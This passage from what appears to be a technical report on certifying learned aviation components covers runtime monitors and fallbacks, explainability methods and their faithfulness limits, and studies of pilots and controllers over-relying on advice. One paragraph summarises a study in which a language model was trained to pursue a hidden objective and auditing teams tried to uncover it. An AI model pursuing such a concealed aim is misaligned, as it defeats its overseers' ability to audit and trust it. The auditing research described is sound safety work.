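Switching early increases the number of false alarms, in which the fallback takes over from a component that would have succeeded. In an invented example, a learned function succeeds in 980 of 1,000 cases and fails in 20. The monitor catches 16 of the failures. The fallback succeeds in 90% of the cases it receives, whatever they are. The table shows the result for different rates of false alarms among the 980 successes.

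| False alarm rate | Successes left to the learned function | Cases sent to the fallback | Successes by the fallback | Total successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 980 | 16 | 14.4 | 994.4 |
| 5% | 931 | 65 | 58.5 | 989.5 |
| 15% | 833 | 163 | 146.7 | 979.7 |
| 20% | 784 | 212 | 190.8 | 974.8 |

Without a monitor there would be 980 successes, so at a false alarm rate of 20% the monitor does more harm than good. Let *p* be the learned function's success rate, *c* the share of failures that the monitor catches, and *q* the fallback's success rate. The monitor breaks even when the false alarm rate is:

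f = c · (1 − p) · q / [ p · (1 − q) ]

The break-even false-alarm rate here is 14.7%. This rate falls as the learned function improves. If the function failed in only 2 cases out of 1,000, the same monitor and fallback would break even at about 1.4%. Developers who improve a model may therefore also have to improve its monitor or its fallback.

The calculation assumes that the fallback is equally likely to succeed in every case, which is often doubtful. Fog or a damaged wing may cause both the learned function and the fallback to fail. If the fallback succeeded in only half of the cases where the monitor caught a real failure, but still in 90% of false alarms, the break-even rate would fall to about 8%.

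Counting successes also treats all failures as equally bad. If the learned function fails by causing collisions and the fallback fails by making unnecessary diversions, an operator might reasonably accept a false alarm rate of 20%. A developer therefore needs to weigh outcomes by the harm they do.

Even with no false alarms, the monitor in the example only reduces the failures from 20 to 5.6. Catastrophic failures in aviation must be far rarer, at no more than 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. If a learned function left its safe limits once in 1,000 flight hours and each such event could destroy the aircraft, the monitor and fallback together could fail in no more than one in a million of those events. Engineers may be able to support such a figure when they can calculate the limits from physics, as with the drone's braking distance, but they have little hope of doing so when they can only estimate from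 samples how often the monitor is right.

### The limits that AFE 87 found

Much of the difficulty lies in the conventional parts, the monitor and the fallback. Redman and colleagues say that the monitor needs a design assurance level that matches the harm the monitored function could do. The monitor and fallback also need enough independence from the learned component, including in their sensors, power and computers, that one fault can't disable them all. For example, if the network and its monitor both relied on the same faulty altimeter, the monitor would not detect the error.

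The fallback has to be good enough for every situation where it might take over. A satellite's fallback may only need to point the antenna at Earth and wait for instructions, but an aircraft's has to keep the plane flying and eventually land it. The fallback may also sit unused for months, so engineers have to check regularly that it hasn't developed a hidden fault. These requirements can make the fallback almost as expensive as a complete conventional system.

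Monitors can also interfere with each other. One might command a climb because it detects rising ground, just as another commands a descent because it detects an aircraft above. Redman and colleagues call for thorough analysis to prove that no such combination is harmful.

According to *Final Report AFE 87*, a monitor of the whole system is effective only if ordinary avionics could perform the function anyway. The learned component can then save fuel or make the ride smoother, and the aircraft loses only that benefit when the monitor switches it off. The Collins altitude adviser would meet this condition, since a conventional algorithm can do the same job more slowly. But manufacturers also want learned components for tasks that conventional software cannot do, and these may have no adequate fallback.

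In such cases, Redman and colleagues suggest monitoring the learned component's internal data and comparing it with a reference model or earlier recordings. A monitor that checks each step before allowing the next can slow the system down, while one that checks in the background detects errors later and leaves the fallback less time. Developers must also know which internal data indicate a problem, which is hard to work out for a large network.

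### The problem of specifying "safe"

A critic could object that a monitor leaves engineers with much the same problem. They use a learned component because they can't write down the correct behaviour, yet a monitor needs a written rule for what is unacceptable. The objection is strongest for perception. Engineers have no written rule for deciding whether an image contains a pedestrian, and if they had one, they wouldn't need the network. Redman and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. A requirement such as "correctly classifies images 93% of the time" describes a long series of images, so a monitor can't use it to judge a single image. They also doubt that developers could make two or three networks independent enough to check each other by voting.

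One reply is that a monitor can check an answer without knowing the right one. Checking that a route stays clear of mountains, for example, is usually much easier than finding the route that burns the least fuel. Redman and colleagues apply this to an autopilot that uses an image classifier to avoid obstacles. Mistaking a balloon for a bird doesn't matter as long as the aircraft keeps a safe distance from both. The monitor can check distances to other aircraft using the positions they broadcast by radio. This would show only that the classifier's mistakes aren't bringing the aircraft too close to the others, not that the classifier works.

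This reply works only if the monitor has another way to detect the obstacle. Balloons, birds and cranes do not normally broadcast their positions. If the camera is the only sensor that can detect a crane and the network misses it, the monitor will leave the crane out when it calculates a safe distance. Adding radar could solve this, but then the safety case depends on how well the radar detects cranes.

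Pai's detector of No Entry signs raises the same issue. A monitor with satellite positioning and an airport map could warn the crew whenever the aircraft approached a closed taxiway, without recognising any signs. This would cover permanent signs, so the network adds little for those. The camera is most useful for temporary signs missing from the map, which the monitor would not cover.

A monitor could do more for the drone that refuels in flight. If the tanker and the drone share accurate positions, the monitor can check their distance and closing speed, and a conventional controller can make the drone back away if either is unsafe. No simple rule can confirm that the network has found the basket, so the drone might still miss it, but it could then back off and try again.

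## Explanations as evidence for the certifier

A monitor can limit the harm from a network's mistakes, but it does not show a certifier how the network reaches its answers. Because engineers cannot trace a trained weight to a requirement, some researchers and regulators want explanations to supply part of the missing evidence. These explanations come from explainable AI, methods that describe in terms people can use why a model gave an output or what it computes.

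*Explainable AI* (Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo, 2026) argues that explainability methods would let people audit automated systems, and names certification as one of three main uses, alongside scientific discovery and engineering design. *Towards certifiable AI in aviation* (Bello, Geißler and colleagues, 2024) includes "What drives the system's decisions?" among three questions that must be answered about any safety-critical system. The other two are whether the system suits its task and whether it withstands errors and attacks.

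The FAA is more cautious. Its roadmap acknowledges that conventional methods assume a designer can explain every aspect of a design, but treats the explainability of AI as a research topic. It also proposes an industry standard for validating some learned models as black boxes, from their inputs and outputs alone, so developers who used it would not need to explain the models' inner workings.

### What EASA asks for

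EASA defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an application produces its results, in suitable detail and at a suitable time. Issue 02 of its concept paper separates explanations for the people who operate a system from those for developers, certifiers, maintenance staff and accident investigators. The table gives the main objectives for the second group.

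| Objective | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| EXP-01 and EXP-02 | Identify who needs explanations, apart from the system's users, and what they need them for |
| EXP-03 | Choose and document methods that meet those needs |
| EXP-04 | Provide a measure of confidence in the component's outputs |
| EXP-05 to EXP-07 | Monitor whether inputs, outputs and confidence stay within set limits |
| EXP-08 | Record the results of that monitoring |

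Under EXP-02, explanations should at least strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, help detect bias left in the model, and support the claim that the model has no unintended behaviour. For EXP-03, EASA refers to methods in a 2021 report it wrote with the Swiss company Daedalean. Some of these methods describe the whole model, for example by finding the images that most strongly activate one of its units, while others describe a single output, for example with a heat map of the pixels that influenced it. EASA calls these examples illustrative, and the objectives in the table set no numerical threshold for an explanation's accuracy.

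EASA treats explanations as a supplement to other evidence. It considers explainability impractical unless learning assurance has already given confidence in the model's performance. But it accepts that learning assurance may not make a neural network's inner design clear enough, and explanations are supposed to fill that gap.

Luettig and colleagues judged all the explainability objectives inapplicable to their lamp detector because it does not interact with the crew. That reason does not fit the objectives in the table, which are aimed at people other than the crew. Tests of the detector also show why some of these objectives matter. The network identified every known type of lamp correctly in its training and validation data, but gave a wrong answer for every motor and empty socket, mostly with 100% confidence. A confidence measure taken directly from that network would have been misleading.

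Luettig and colleagues caught these errors with an autoencoder, a second network that compresses its input and tries to reconstruct it. The reconstruction error was typically about 0.00006 for an intact lamp and 0.1 for an unknown device, so the software could reject unfamiliar devices. This is the kind of input monitoring that EXP-05 calls for. However, the autoencoder missed one unfamiliar type of green lamp because it behaved electrically like a blue one.

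### Five ways to explain one decision

A small example helps to compare the methods. Suppose an alarm sounds if its power is on (*a*) and at least one of two detectors (*b* and *c*) has found smoke:

f = a AND (b OR c)

The power is on, the first detector has found smoke and the second has not, so *a* = 1, *b* = 1, *c* = 0 and the alarm sounds.

**Local approximation.** LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) makes many altered copies of an input and runs the model on them. It then fits a simple formula to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. If LIME switches *a* and *b* on and off in all four combinations and weights them equally, the best-fitting formula is 0.5*a* + 0.5*b* − 0.25. The formula correctly treats *a* and *b* as equally important, but its output is wrong by 0.25 in all four cases.

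**Shapley values.** SHAP uses a method from game theory for dividing a reward among players. It starts from a baseline input, changes the features to their actual values one at a time, and records how much each change alters the output. A feature's Shapley value is its average effect over all possible orders. With a baseline of zero, the alarm starts to sound once both *a* and *b* have changed to 1. Each is the later of the two to change in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of one half, and *c* has a value of zero.

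The result depends on the baseline, even for the same model and input. If SHAP instead averages equally over every combination of values for the features it has not yet set, *a* gets 0.42, *b* gets 0.29 and *c* gets −0.08.

**Gradient maps.** A gradient measures how much the output would change if each input changed very slightly. For an image classifier, software can display one value per pixel as a heat map. Integrated gradients, a common variant, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline *x̄* to the actual input *x*. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, give the formula, where *S* is the model's output:

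E(x) = (x − x̄) × ∫ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα, from α = 0 to α = 1

The alarm's logic has no gradient, but the smooth formula a(b + c − bc) gives the same outputs when the inputs are zeros and ones. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients then gives *a* and *b* one half each and *c* nothing, as the first Shapley calculation did.

A sufficient reason is a set of input values that guarantees the output whatever the other inputs are, and that loses this guarantee if any value is removed. To find one, software fixes all the values, then tries to free them one at a time. The software leaves *c* out because freeing it cannot stop the alarm, but keeps *a* and *b* because freeing either one can, so the reason is {*a* = 1, *b* = 1}.

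Of the explanations so far, only the sufficient reason is a guarantee. The Shapley values with a zero baseline would still be one half each if the rule were "*a* OR *b*", even though losing *b* would then no longer silence the alarm.

**Internal features.** Researchers can also look for meaningful quantities inside a network. If one unit in the alarm's network computed "*b* OR *c*", finding it would show that smoke at the second detector could also sound the alarm. The sufficient reason for this input does not show this because it does not include *c*. To check their interpretation, researchers can change the unit's value and see whether the output changes as expected.

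### Whether an explanation describes the model

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model computes. To test gradient maps, Adebayo and colleagues took a network trained to classify photographs and replaced its weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting nearest the output. This destroyed what the network had learned, so a useful map should have changed substantially.

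Basic gradient maps changed when the weights were randomized, and so did maps from GradCAM, which uses the network's last image-processing layer. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM produced almost the same maps even when all the weights were random. Their maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any training. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) notes that these methods had scored well on other measures of quality.

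In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the images. A certifier could therefore receive a convincing heat map from a network that had learned nothing useful.

With integrated gradients, a bird's outline remained visible in the map after several groups of layers had been randomized, but the ranking of the pixels by their signed scores lost almost all resemblance to the original as soon as the top layers changed. A reviewer looking at the picture might therefore miss damage that a numerical comparison could detect. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) also finds integrated gradients unconvincing on this test.

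*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every tested method that leaves gradients unmodified responded to random weights. It suggests that random weights may also make a network's output less smooth, which adds noise to the map, so some of the change might come from noise instead of the loss of what the network had learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023), which extends the tests to networks that locate objects, describes them as very basic. Passing is a minimum requirement, because a method that turned the weights into random colours would pass the random-weights test.

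Shapley values have a different problem, which exact calculation does not solve. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that they can assign a nonzero value to a feature that is irrelevant to a decision and zero to a relevant one. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient reason. In a decision-tree example from *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), the irrelevant feature gets the largest value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of inputs.

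Suppose a rule permits landing by day, and at night only if three runway lights are all on. It is night and all three lights are on. The lights are enough to guarantee permission, since landing would also be permitted by day, so "night" is irrelevant in this sense. But if all 16 combinations of inputs are equally likely, each light gets a Shapley value of 0.23 and "night" gets −0.27, the largest in absolute value.

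Night makes permission less likely on average, so its Shapley value is informative about average influence, but it doesn't show what guaranteed this particular decision. The value would mislead a certifier who wanted to know which failures could cause the permission to be withdrawn, because only the lights matter for that.

SHAP also has difficulty with related inputs. Suppose a model receives the same altitude reading twice but uses only one copy. If SHAP accounts for the copies always matching, it divides the credit between them, although the model ignores one. If it varies them separately, it tests the model on impossible inputs in which the copies disagree. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, conclude that solutions to such problems add complexity, such as the need to reason about causes.

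### Explainers that vary from run to run

Some explanation methods are themselves random. LIME usually alters copies of the input at random, so it can give different explanations of the same decision even when the model is deterministic.

Suppose two parts of an image have effects of 0.12 and 0.10 in the best-fitting formula. LIME switches each part off in about half of 1,000 random copies, and the formula's typical error is 0.4. Each estimated effect has a standard error of about 0.025, so LIME would rank the two parts in the wrong order in about 29% of runs. With 100,000 copies this would almost never happen, but it would require evaluating the model 100 times as many times.

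SHAP often has to sample as well, because an exact calculation considers every subset of the features. Ten features have 1,024 subsets, while 30 have more than a billion. SmoothGrad, another method that Adebayo and colleagues tested, adds random noise to many copies of an image and averages their gradient maps:

E(x) = (1/N) · Σ M(x + gᵢ), summed from i = 1 to i = N

Here *M* is the original map and each *gᵢ* is a separate draw of noise.

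Developers can make all these methods repeatable by fixing the random seed. In 2019, Zafar and Khan went further with DLIME, which replaces LIME's random copies with a group of similar records from the training data. But a repeatable explanation can still be wrong. In the example above, a method with a fixed seed might rank the two parts of the image in the wrong order every time.

Explanations can also change when the input changes only slightly. Adebayo and colleagues cite two studies in which researchers manipulated explanations in unintended ways. If the model's answer stays the same while its explanation changes completely, a certifier can't tell from one explanation what the model would use in similar cases. Developers should therefore test the explainer on slightly altered inputs as well as on repeated runs, and report both results.

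### Decisions that nobody has explained

LIME, SHAP and gradient maps explain one decision at a time. Even if a developer produces 10,000 heat maps, the network may rely on something else in its next decision. Like a finite set of tests, the heat maps cannot cover every possible input, and the certifier also has to interpret thousands of them.

A sufficient reason covers more inputs. For the alarm, {*a* = 1, *b* = 1} covers two of the eight possible inputs. An explanation that fixes 10 of 30 yes-or-no variables covers about a million inputs.

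For camera images, this advantage is much smaller than it appears. A reason that fixes 2,000 of an image's 10,000 pixels covers an enormous number of images, but only those in which all 2,000 pixels have exactly the same brightness as in the original. Camera noise makes that almost impossible, even in the next image of the same sign. The guarantee also covers only what the network will answer, not whether that answer is correct. If the network mistakes an advertisement for a No Entry sign, a sufficient reason can prove that it will make the same mistake in all the covered images.

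Calculating these reasons is slow for neural networks because each attempt to free an input requires a proof. If each proof took 11 minutes, as Reluplex averaged in one of its collision-avoidance tests, explaining one decision would take about an hour for a network with five inputs and more than two months for an image with 10,000 pixels. Newer tools are faster, but image networks are usually much larger than the network in that test. Small decision trees are far easier to explain because software can follow the path to a decision and remove the unnecessary conditions.

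Wu, Wu and Barrett simplified the problem in 2023 with VeriX, which allows the remaining pixels to change only slightly. They applied it to images of road signs and to a network that guides a taxiing aircraft. The smaller range makes proof more practical, but the guarantee no longer covers large changes, such as a shadow across the sign.

According to Vinuesa and colleagues, gradient-based versions of SHAP can calculate scores for hundreds of millions of points in parallel, but the resulting explanations are not guaranteed. Guaranteed explanations are available only for small inputs. No method yet offers both speed and a guarantee for the networks that process camera images.

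Studying internal features could reveal behaviour across many inputs, since the same units process all of them, but the results so far are partial. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic replaced parts of a language model with more readable features and traced how these produced its answers. They reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the readable version chose the same next token as the original in about half of cases. An aircraft's sign detector would be much smaller than that language model and so might be easier to study, but a certifier would also need explanations for the cases that such methods leave unexplained.

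### What a certifier can do with an explanation

Suppose a developer submits a heat map showing that a sign detector relies mainly on the red edge of a No Entry sign and hardly on its white bar. The certifier needs a rule for deciding whether this is acceptable. A rule that at least 80% of the heat must fall on the sign would be easy to check, but a detector could meet it and still confuse No Entry signs with other red signs.

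A better use of the map is to design a test. If the detector seems to depend on red edges, engineers can collect images of other red signs, and of No Entry signs whose edges have faded, and measure how often the detector makes mistakes. The results are useful evidence even if the map was wrong, because the map only helped the engineers decide what to test.

If the developer wants to rely on the explanation, the software that produced it becomes part of the evidence. Luettig and colleagues describe how aviation's rules distinguish development tools that can put an error into the product from those that can only fail to detect one. The second kind needs more scrutiny if developers use it to justify skipping other checks. An explainer that only suggests extra tests might not need formal qualification, but one used to justify a smaller test programme probably would. Similarly, EASA may exempt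 tools from qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs. It is hard to see how anyone could do this for a heat map, because nobody has the correct map to compare it with.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a teaching case based on research by the Alan Turing Institute and Britain's air traffic service, describes a hypothetical trial in which a fixed policy recommends turns and changes of altitude to a controller. Engineers trained the policy with rewards for keeping aircraft apart, staying close to planned routes and avoiding excessive commands. If these rewards gave too little weight to a rare but dangerous situation, the policy would be consistently wrong in that situation, and the case study warns that explanations alone might not reveal the error.

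A faithful explanation of one turn might show that the policy responded to a nearby aircraft, but not that the engineers had given safety too little weight. The case study therefore calls for records of why the engineers chose each reward and which traffic conditions the simulations covered. It also suggests varying the weight of each reward to see how the policy's priorities change. A regulator could compare those priorities with the standards that human controllers must meet, which is more useful for approval than a list of influential inputs.

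### The case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that developers should use models that people can read from the start. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she points out that a simple explanation cannot match a complicated model everywhere. If it did, the developer could use the explanation in place of the model. An explanation that matches the model on 90% of inputs is wrong on the other 10%, and a user may not know which inputs those are.

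Rudin also disputes that readable models have to be less accurate. Many models often fit the same data about equally well, so there is a good chance that one of them is simple. For example, a list of three rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicted whether a defendant would be arrested again about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary program used in American courts.

Luettig and colleagues' lamp detector may be a similar case. They found that a single parameter could describe how the electrical curves of their four colours of lamp differed. A few thresholds on that parameter might have identified the lamps without a neural network, and engineers could have traced each threshold to a requirement. The thresholds would still have confused the unusual green lamp with a blue one, because making the rules readable would not have added the missing information.

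The argument is weaker for cameras, because nobody knows a short set of rules that recognises a sign from its pixels. Rudin supports networks that compare parts of an image with typical examples and show the user the matches. But another part of the network decides what counts as similar, and that part is still difficult to read. Even models made of simple rules can become unreadable when they are large, as happened with the collision avoidance decision trees, which had millions of nodes.

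Rudin's point about inaccurate explanations also applies to some methods more than others. A sufficient reason, for example, is exact for all the inputs it covers, although it does not describe the whole model and could not replace it.

Vinuesa and colleagues agree with part of Rudin's case. They recommend methods that find short equations to fit the data, and in science they would sometimes accept a less accurate model if it revealed a general principle. Their example is Kepler's elliptical orbits, which they describe as less accurate than Ptolemy's system but simpler and more general. A manufacturer has less freedom to accept lower accuracy, because it could mean more dangerous failures. But if a readable model meets the safety target, a slightly more accurate network may not be worth the extra work of certifying it.

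### Finding faults and gaps in the data

Explanations have been most useful for finding models that rely on the wrong cues. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf was in snow and no husky was. Of 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, ten trusted the classifier after seeing its predictions, and three trusted it after also seeing LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow. The explanations also showed how to fix the classifier, by adding photographs of wolves without snow and huskies with it.

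That fault was easy to recognise once the students saw the snow. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested harder cases in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). The methods they tested could help people confirm a false cue they already suspected, but were much less useful when people did not know what to look for. Cues that are hard to see, such as a slight blur, were especially difficult to detect. A set of reasonable-looking heat maps is therefore weak evidence that a model has no such fault.

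Anthropic ran a more realistic test in 2025. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only prompt the model, failed. The successful teams searched the training data as well as the model's internal features, so the result does not show how much the explanations contributed. But it suggests that a certifier should ask for more than the ability to run the finished model.

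Explanations may also help after an accident. Once investigators have reproduced a decision from recorded inputs, they can try several explanation methods on it, then change the suspected cause, such as glare in one corner of the image, and see whether the model's answer changes. For this reason, EASA includes safety investigators among the people who need explanations.

No explanation method in these studies has shown how often a model will fail in service. Pai's sign detector would still need its thousands of independent test images even if every answer came with a perfect explanation. Heat maps and Shapley values have not replaced the trace from requirements to code, because they describe what influenced an answer, not whether the influence was correct. Sufficient reasons come closer to replacing it for small models with a few meaningful inputs, where engineers can compare each reason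 with a written requirement.

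## Explanations for the operator

Explanations may also help the people who work with a model after its approval. A pilot, air traffic controller or doctor who can see why a system gave its advice might notice when that advice is wrong. If users caught such errors reliably, a regulator could accept a component that still makes some, and developers could keep more of its flexibility. Experiments offer limited support for this, and in some, users who saw more of a system's reasoning checked its advice less.

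### What EASA asks of explanations in use

EASA's concept paper bases the need for explanations on how the person and the system share the work. A system that only improves what the crew sees, such as a better traffic display, needs nothing beyond existing cockpit rules. Explanations become necessary once a system supports a decision, such as by proposing a diversion airport. They become unnecessary again only when a system is fully autonomous and has no user.

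An explanation should be clear and help the user judge whether the system's decision is appropriate. It might include the system's goal, the factors it weighed, the sources of its data, and any trade-off it made between risk and cost. The right amount of detail depends on the user's experience and the time available. EASA adds that users who trust the system may accept less detail. Giving them less is questionable as a safety measure, because they are probably the most likely to follow wrong advice.

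Some explanation comes before the flight, in training that teaches users how the system works so that they can later interpret its behaviour themselves. During the flight, the system should inform the crew before it does something that affects the aircraft, such as lowering the landing gear. EASA sees "no need or benefit" in a real-time explanation in a time-critical situation, when the explanation can be given afterwards.

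Developers must also ensure that each explanation is valid, but EASA suggests no method for doing so. As with explanations for certifiers, a convincing explanation of a decision might not describe what the model computed.

### How users change the error rate

To catch an error, the user needs time to compare the explanation with other information. The explanation of wrong advice also has to look different from the explanation of right advice, or the explanations will only make the user more confident in both. The user then has to reject the wrong advice.

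Rejecting advice helps only if the user then makes a better decision. Let *e* be the share of advice that is wrong, *d* the share of wrong advice that the user rejects, *f* the share of right advice that the user rejects, and *h* the user's error rate after rejecting advice. Then:

combined error rate = e · (1 − d) + [ e · d + (1 − e) · f ] · h

Suppose 4% of a system's advice is wrong, and users who reject advice then make the wrong decision 10% of the time. The table uses invented rejection rates.

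| User | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | Combined error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0% | 0% | 4.0% |
| Sees no explanations | 50% | 5% | 2.7% |
| Sees explanations that make all advice more persuasive | 25% | 2% | 3.3% |
| Sees explanations that expose more errors | 70% | 5% | 2.0% |
| Distrusts the system | 50% | 30% | 5.1% |

The persuasive explanations increase the error rate from 2.7% to 3.3%, but a researcher who measured only trust or acceptance would consider them successful. The distrustful user catches half of the system's errors but still does more harm than good. Experiments therefore need to include wrong advice as well as correct advice, and to count how often users reject each.

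### Air traffic controllers

*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in which British controllers watched two programs direct simulated traffic. One, Hawk, follows rules and decides one instruction at a time, while the other, Falcon, calculates plans for many aircraft together. For a selected aircraft, the display marked the other aircraft that had influenced the program's decision, and with Falcon it also showed the planned routes.

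The markings helped the controllers diagnose poor decisions. In one case, Hawk treated an aircraft as a risk because a faster one was catching up with it. The controllers objected that the faster aircraft was gaining at only 12 knots. At that rate, it would take 25 minutes to close the gap by five nautical miles, the minimum horizontal separation. In another case, they could not understand why Hawk kept giving headings to an aircraft that could have resumed its own navigation. They found Falcon's complete plans useful but hard to take in.

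This is encouraging evidence that experts can recognise faulty reasoning if the display uses concepts from their work. But the results are preliminary, and Procter and colleagues report neither error rates nor a comparison with controllers who saw no explanations. The controllers were also there to comment on the programs, which probably made them more critical than they would be during a busy shift.

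A larger experiment, part of the European project MAHALO, tested 36 controllers in two countries. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* (Westin, Borst and colleagues) presents the study, and *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) summarises its results. A machine-learning system advised controllers on how to keep aircraft apart. It showed its advice as a simple line, a diagram of the possible solutions, or a diagram with text. The advice matched either the individual controller's habits, the group's average, or a calculated optimum.

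The type of display had no overall effect on how controllers responded to the advice, though its effect depended partly on how well the advice matched their habits. They responded more positively when the advice kept aircraft as far apart as they personally preferred. Cocchioni and colleagues also report that users rejected some valid solutions simply because they would have solved the problem differently. Such rejections increase *f* in the calculation above.

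They conclude that a system can be effective without being transparent, and that the benefits were greatest when the advice closely matched the controller's own style. That may be true of whether controllers accept advice, but it is a doubtful basis for catching errors, because a system that imitates a controller's habits may repeat the controller's mistakes, and the controller is unlikely to object to them.

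A related project, ARTIMATION, compared unexplained advice with a heat map of possible solutions and a step-by-step visual story, using 11 professional controllers and 10 students. The professionals were less optimistic than the students that the visualisations would improve performance, and participants considered them more useful for planning than for urgent work. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about its own tool, which replays each step of a program's reasoning. The paper calls this detail essential for validation but an unnecessary mental burden in routine operations.

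### Pilots who checked less

NASA tested explanations with a program that recommends airports for aircraft that cannot land at their destinations. In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues asked 12 airline pilots to act as ground operators and divert six aircraft under time pressure in each of six scenarios. The program always gave its recommendation and basic facts. Sometimes it also gave the estimated chance of landing at the first attempt, and sometimes it gave the reasons for that estimate as well.

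With the basic display, pilots checked the weather report or approach chart behind a recommendation 62–65% of the time. When they also saw the estimate, with or without reasons, they checked 28–44% of the time and trusted the program more. Adding reasons to the estimate did not significantly change how often they checked.

The estimate also changed where pilots looked. When the program rated its recommendation as low-risk, the share of cases in which they looked at other airports fell from 74% to about 38%. When it rated the recommendation as high-risk, they looked at alternatives about as often as before. This is a sensible use of limited time if the ratings are right, but pilots would be less likely to look for a better option if the program rated a dangerous landing as low-risk. Sadler and colleagues did not test that, because the program always recommended the airport it had calculated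 to be best.

### Pilots who followed wrong advice

*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang et al., 2024) included flawed advice in a flight simulator study in which 32 airline pilots chose diversions. In one scenario, Hamburg airport closed and the system recommended Hanover, a plausible choice nearby, without accounting for the many other aircraft that would also divert there. The researchers counted how many pilots chose Hanover without considering the traffic.

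| What the pilots saw | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Risk relative to the basic table (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| A basic table of airports | 1 of 8 | – |
| Recommendations, with colours marking possible problems | 6 of 8 | 6 (0.92–39.18) |
| Colours only, available throughout the flight | 4 of 8 | 4 (0.56–28.40) |
| Recommendations and colours, with support throughout the flight | 3 of 8 | 3 (0.39–23.07) |

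Only the second row differs significantly from the first, and the wide intervals make the size of the effect very uncertain. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the recommendations from the effect of the colours that helped explain them. The colours did influence some pilots, though. Many found it hard to ignore the system's red marking of Berlin's slightly wet runway, even though they considered the runway safe.

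More time would not have solved the problem, because the pilots were under no time pressure in this scenario. The researchers had also told them that the system ignored anything not shown in the table, which is the sort of preparation EASA expects from training, but this did not solve the problem either. Two pilots in the second group did think of the traffic, and both had set the recommendations aside to reason for themselves.

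In interviews, 17 pilots asked what the system took into account, for example whether its fuel figures included the final reserve. Only three asked why it had made a particular recommendation. A short list of the factors the system leaves out might therefore be more useful than an explanation of its calculation. In the Hamburg scenario, a "traffic not considered" note beside the recommendation would have pointed directly to the error, although the experiment did not test one.

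Advice can also bias pilots who know it is wrong. Friesen, Borst and colleagues (2022), in *Human-automation interaction for helicopter flight*, gave eight helicopter pilots a display that suggested one route, a display that showed which routes were possible, and a basic map. They created situations that the advisory software could not handle well. In these situations, pilots chose the best route 6 out of 16 times with the suggested route and 14 out of 16 times with each of the other two displays. They still preferred the display that suggested a route.

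In half of these situations, new bad weather appeared across the suggested route. No pilot flew into this obvious danger, but four of the eight went around it in the direction of the original suggestion and missed the less visible problem that this way was longer. The display of possible routes gave the pilots information without recommending one, but many found it hard to use, and their decisions were no better than with the basic map.

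### Doctors and other users

Over-reliance on computers is much older than machine learning. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes a study of student volunteers in simulated cockpit tasks. When researchers had the computer give wrong instructions, the students made errors about 65% of the time, even though the flight instruments contradicted the computer.

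*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger test in medicine, in which 457 American clinicians diagnosed the causes of breathing failure in written cases with chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. A good model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points if it also displayed heat maps.

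The researchers also used deliberately biased models, including one that overestimated the probability of pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. These models reduced clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The heat maps highlighted parts of the image that were irrelevant to the diagnosis, which was a clue to the error, but most clinicians evidently did not recognise it or did not act on it.

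Other experiments help to explain when users respond to such clues. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law school admission questions with help from AI. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes in five studies with 731 participants. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard to solve alone but the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check. A user can see whether a highlighted path crosses a wall, but has no comparable way to check a highlighted word in a review.

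Experience with a system may not help either. In a doctoral thesis based partly on simple tasks with lay users, Zhang reports that people were particularly prone to over-rely on AI when decisions were difficult and after they had used it repeatedly. A pilot in an emergency would face both conditions with an adviser that had been right many times before.

### Functions too fast to check

Many functions leave no time for an explanation. At 30 knots, Pai's sign detector has to work from 85 metres away to leave room for detecting the sign, reacting and braking. If the pilot spent five seconds more reading an explanation, the aircraft would travel another 77 metres, so the detector would have to work from about 162 metres, nearly twice as far. A better response to the warning is to look out of the window for the sign.

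A flight controller that updates 50 times a second will have issued dozens more commands by the time a person notices a wrong one, so an explanation would come too late to act on. Explanations can still prepare pilots in training or help investigators afterwards, but protection during the flight has to come from the component itself or from an automatic monitor.

### Credit for human checking

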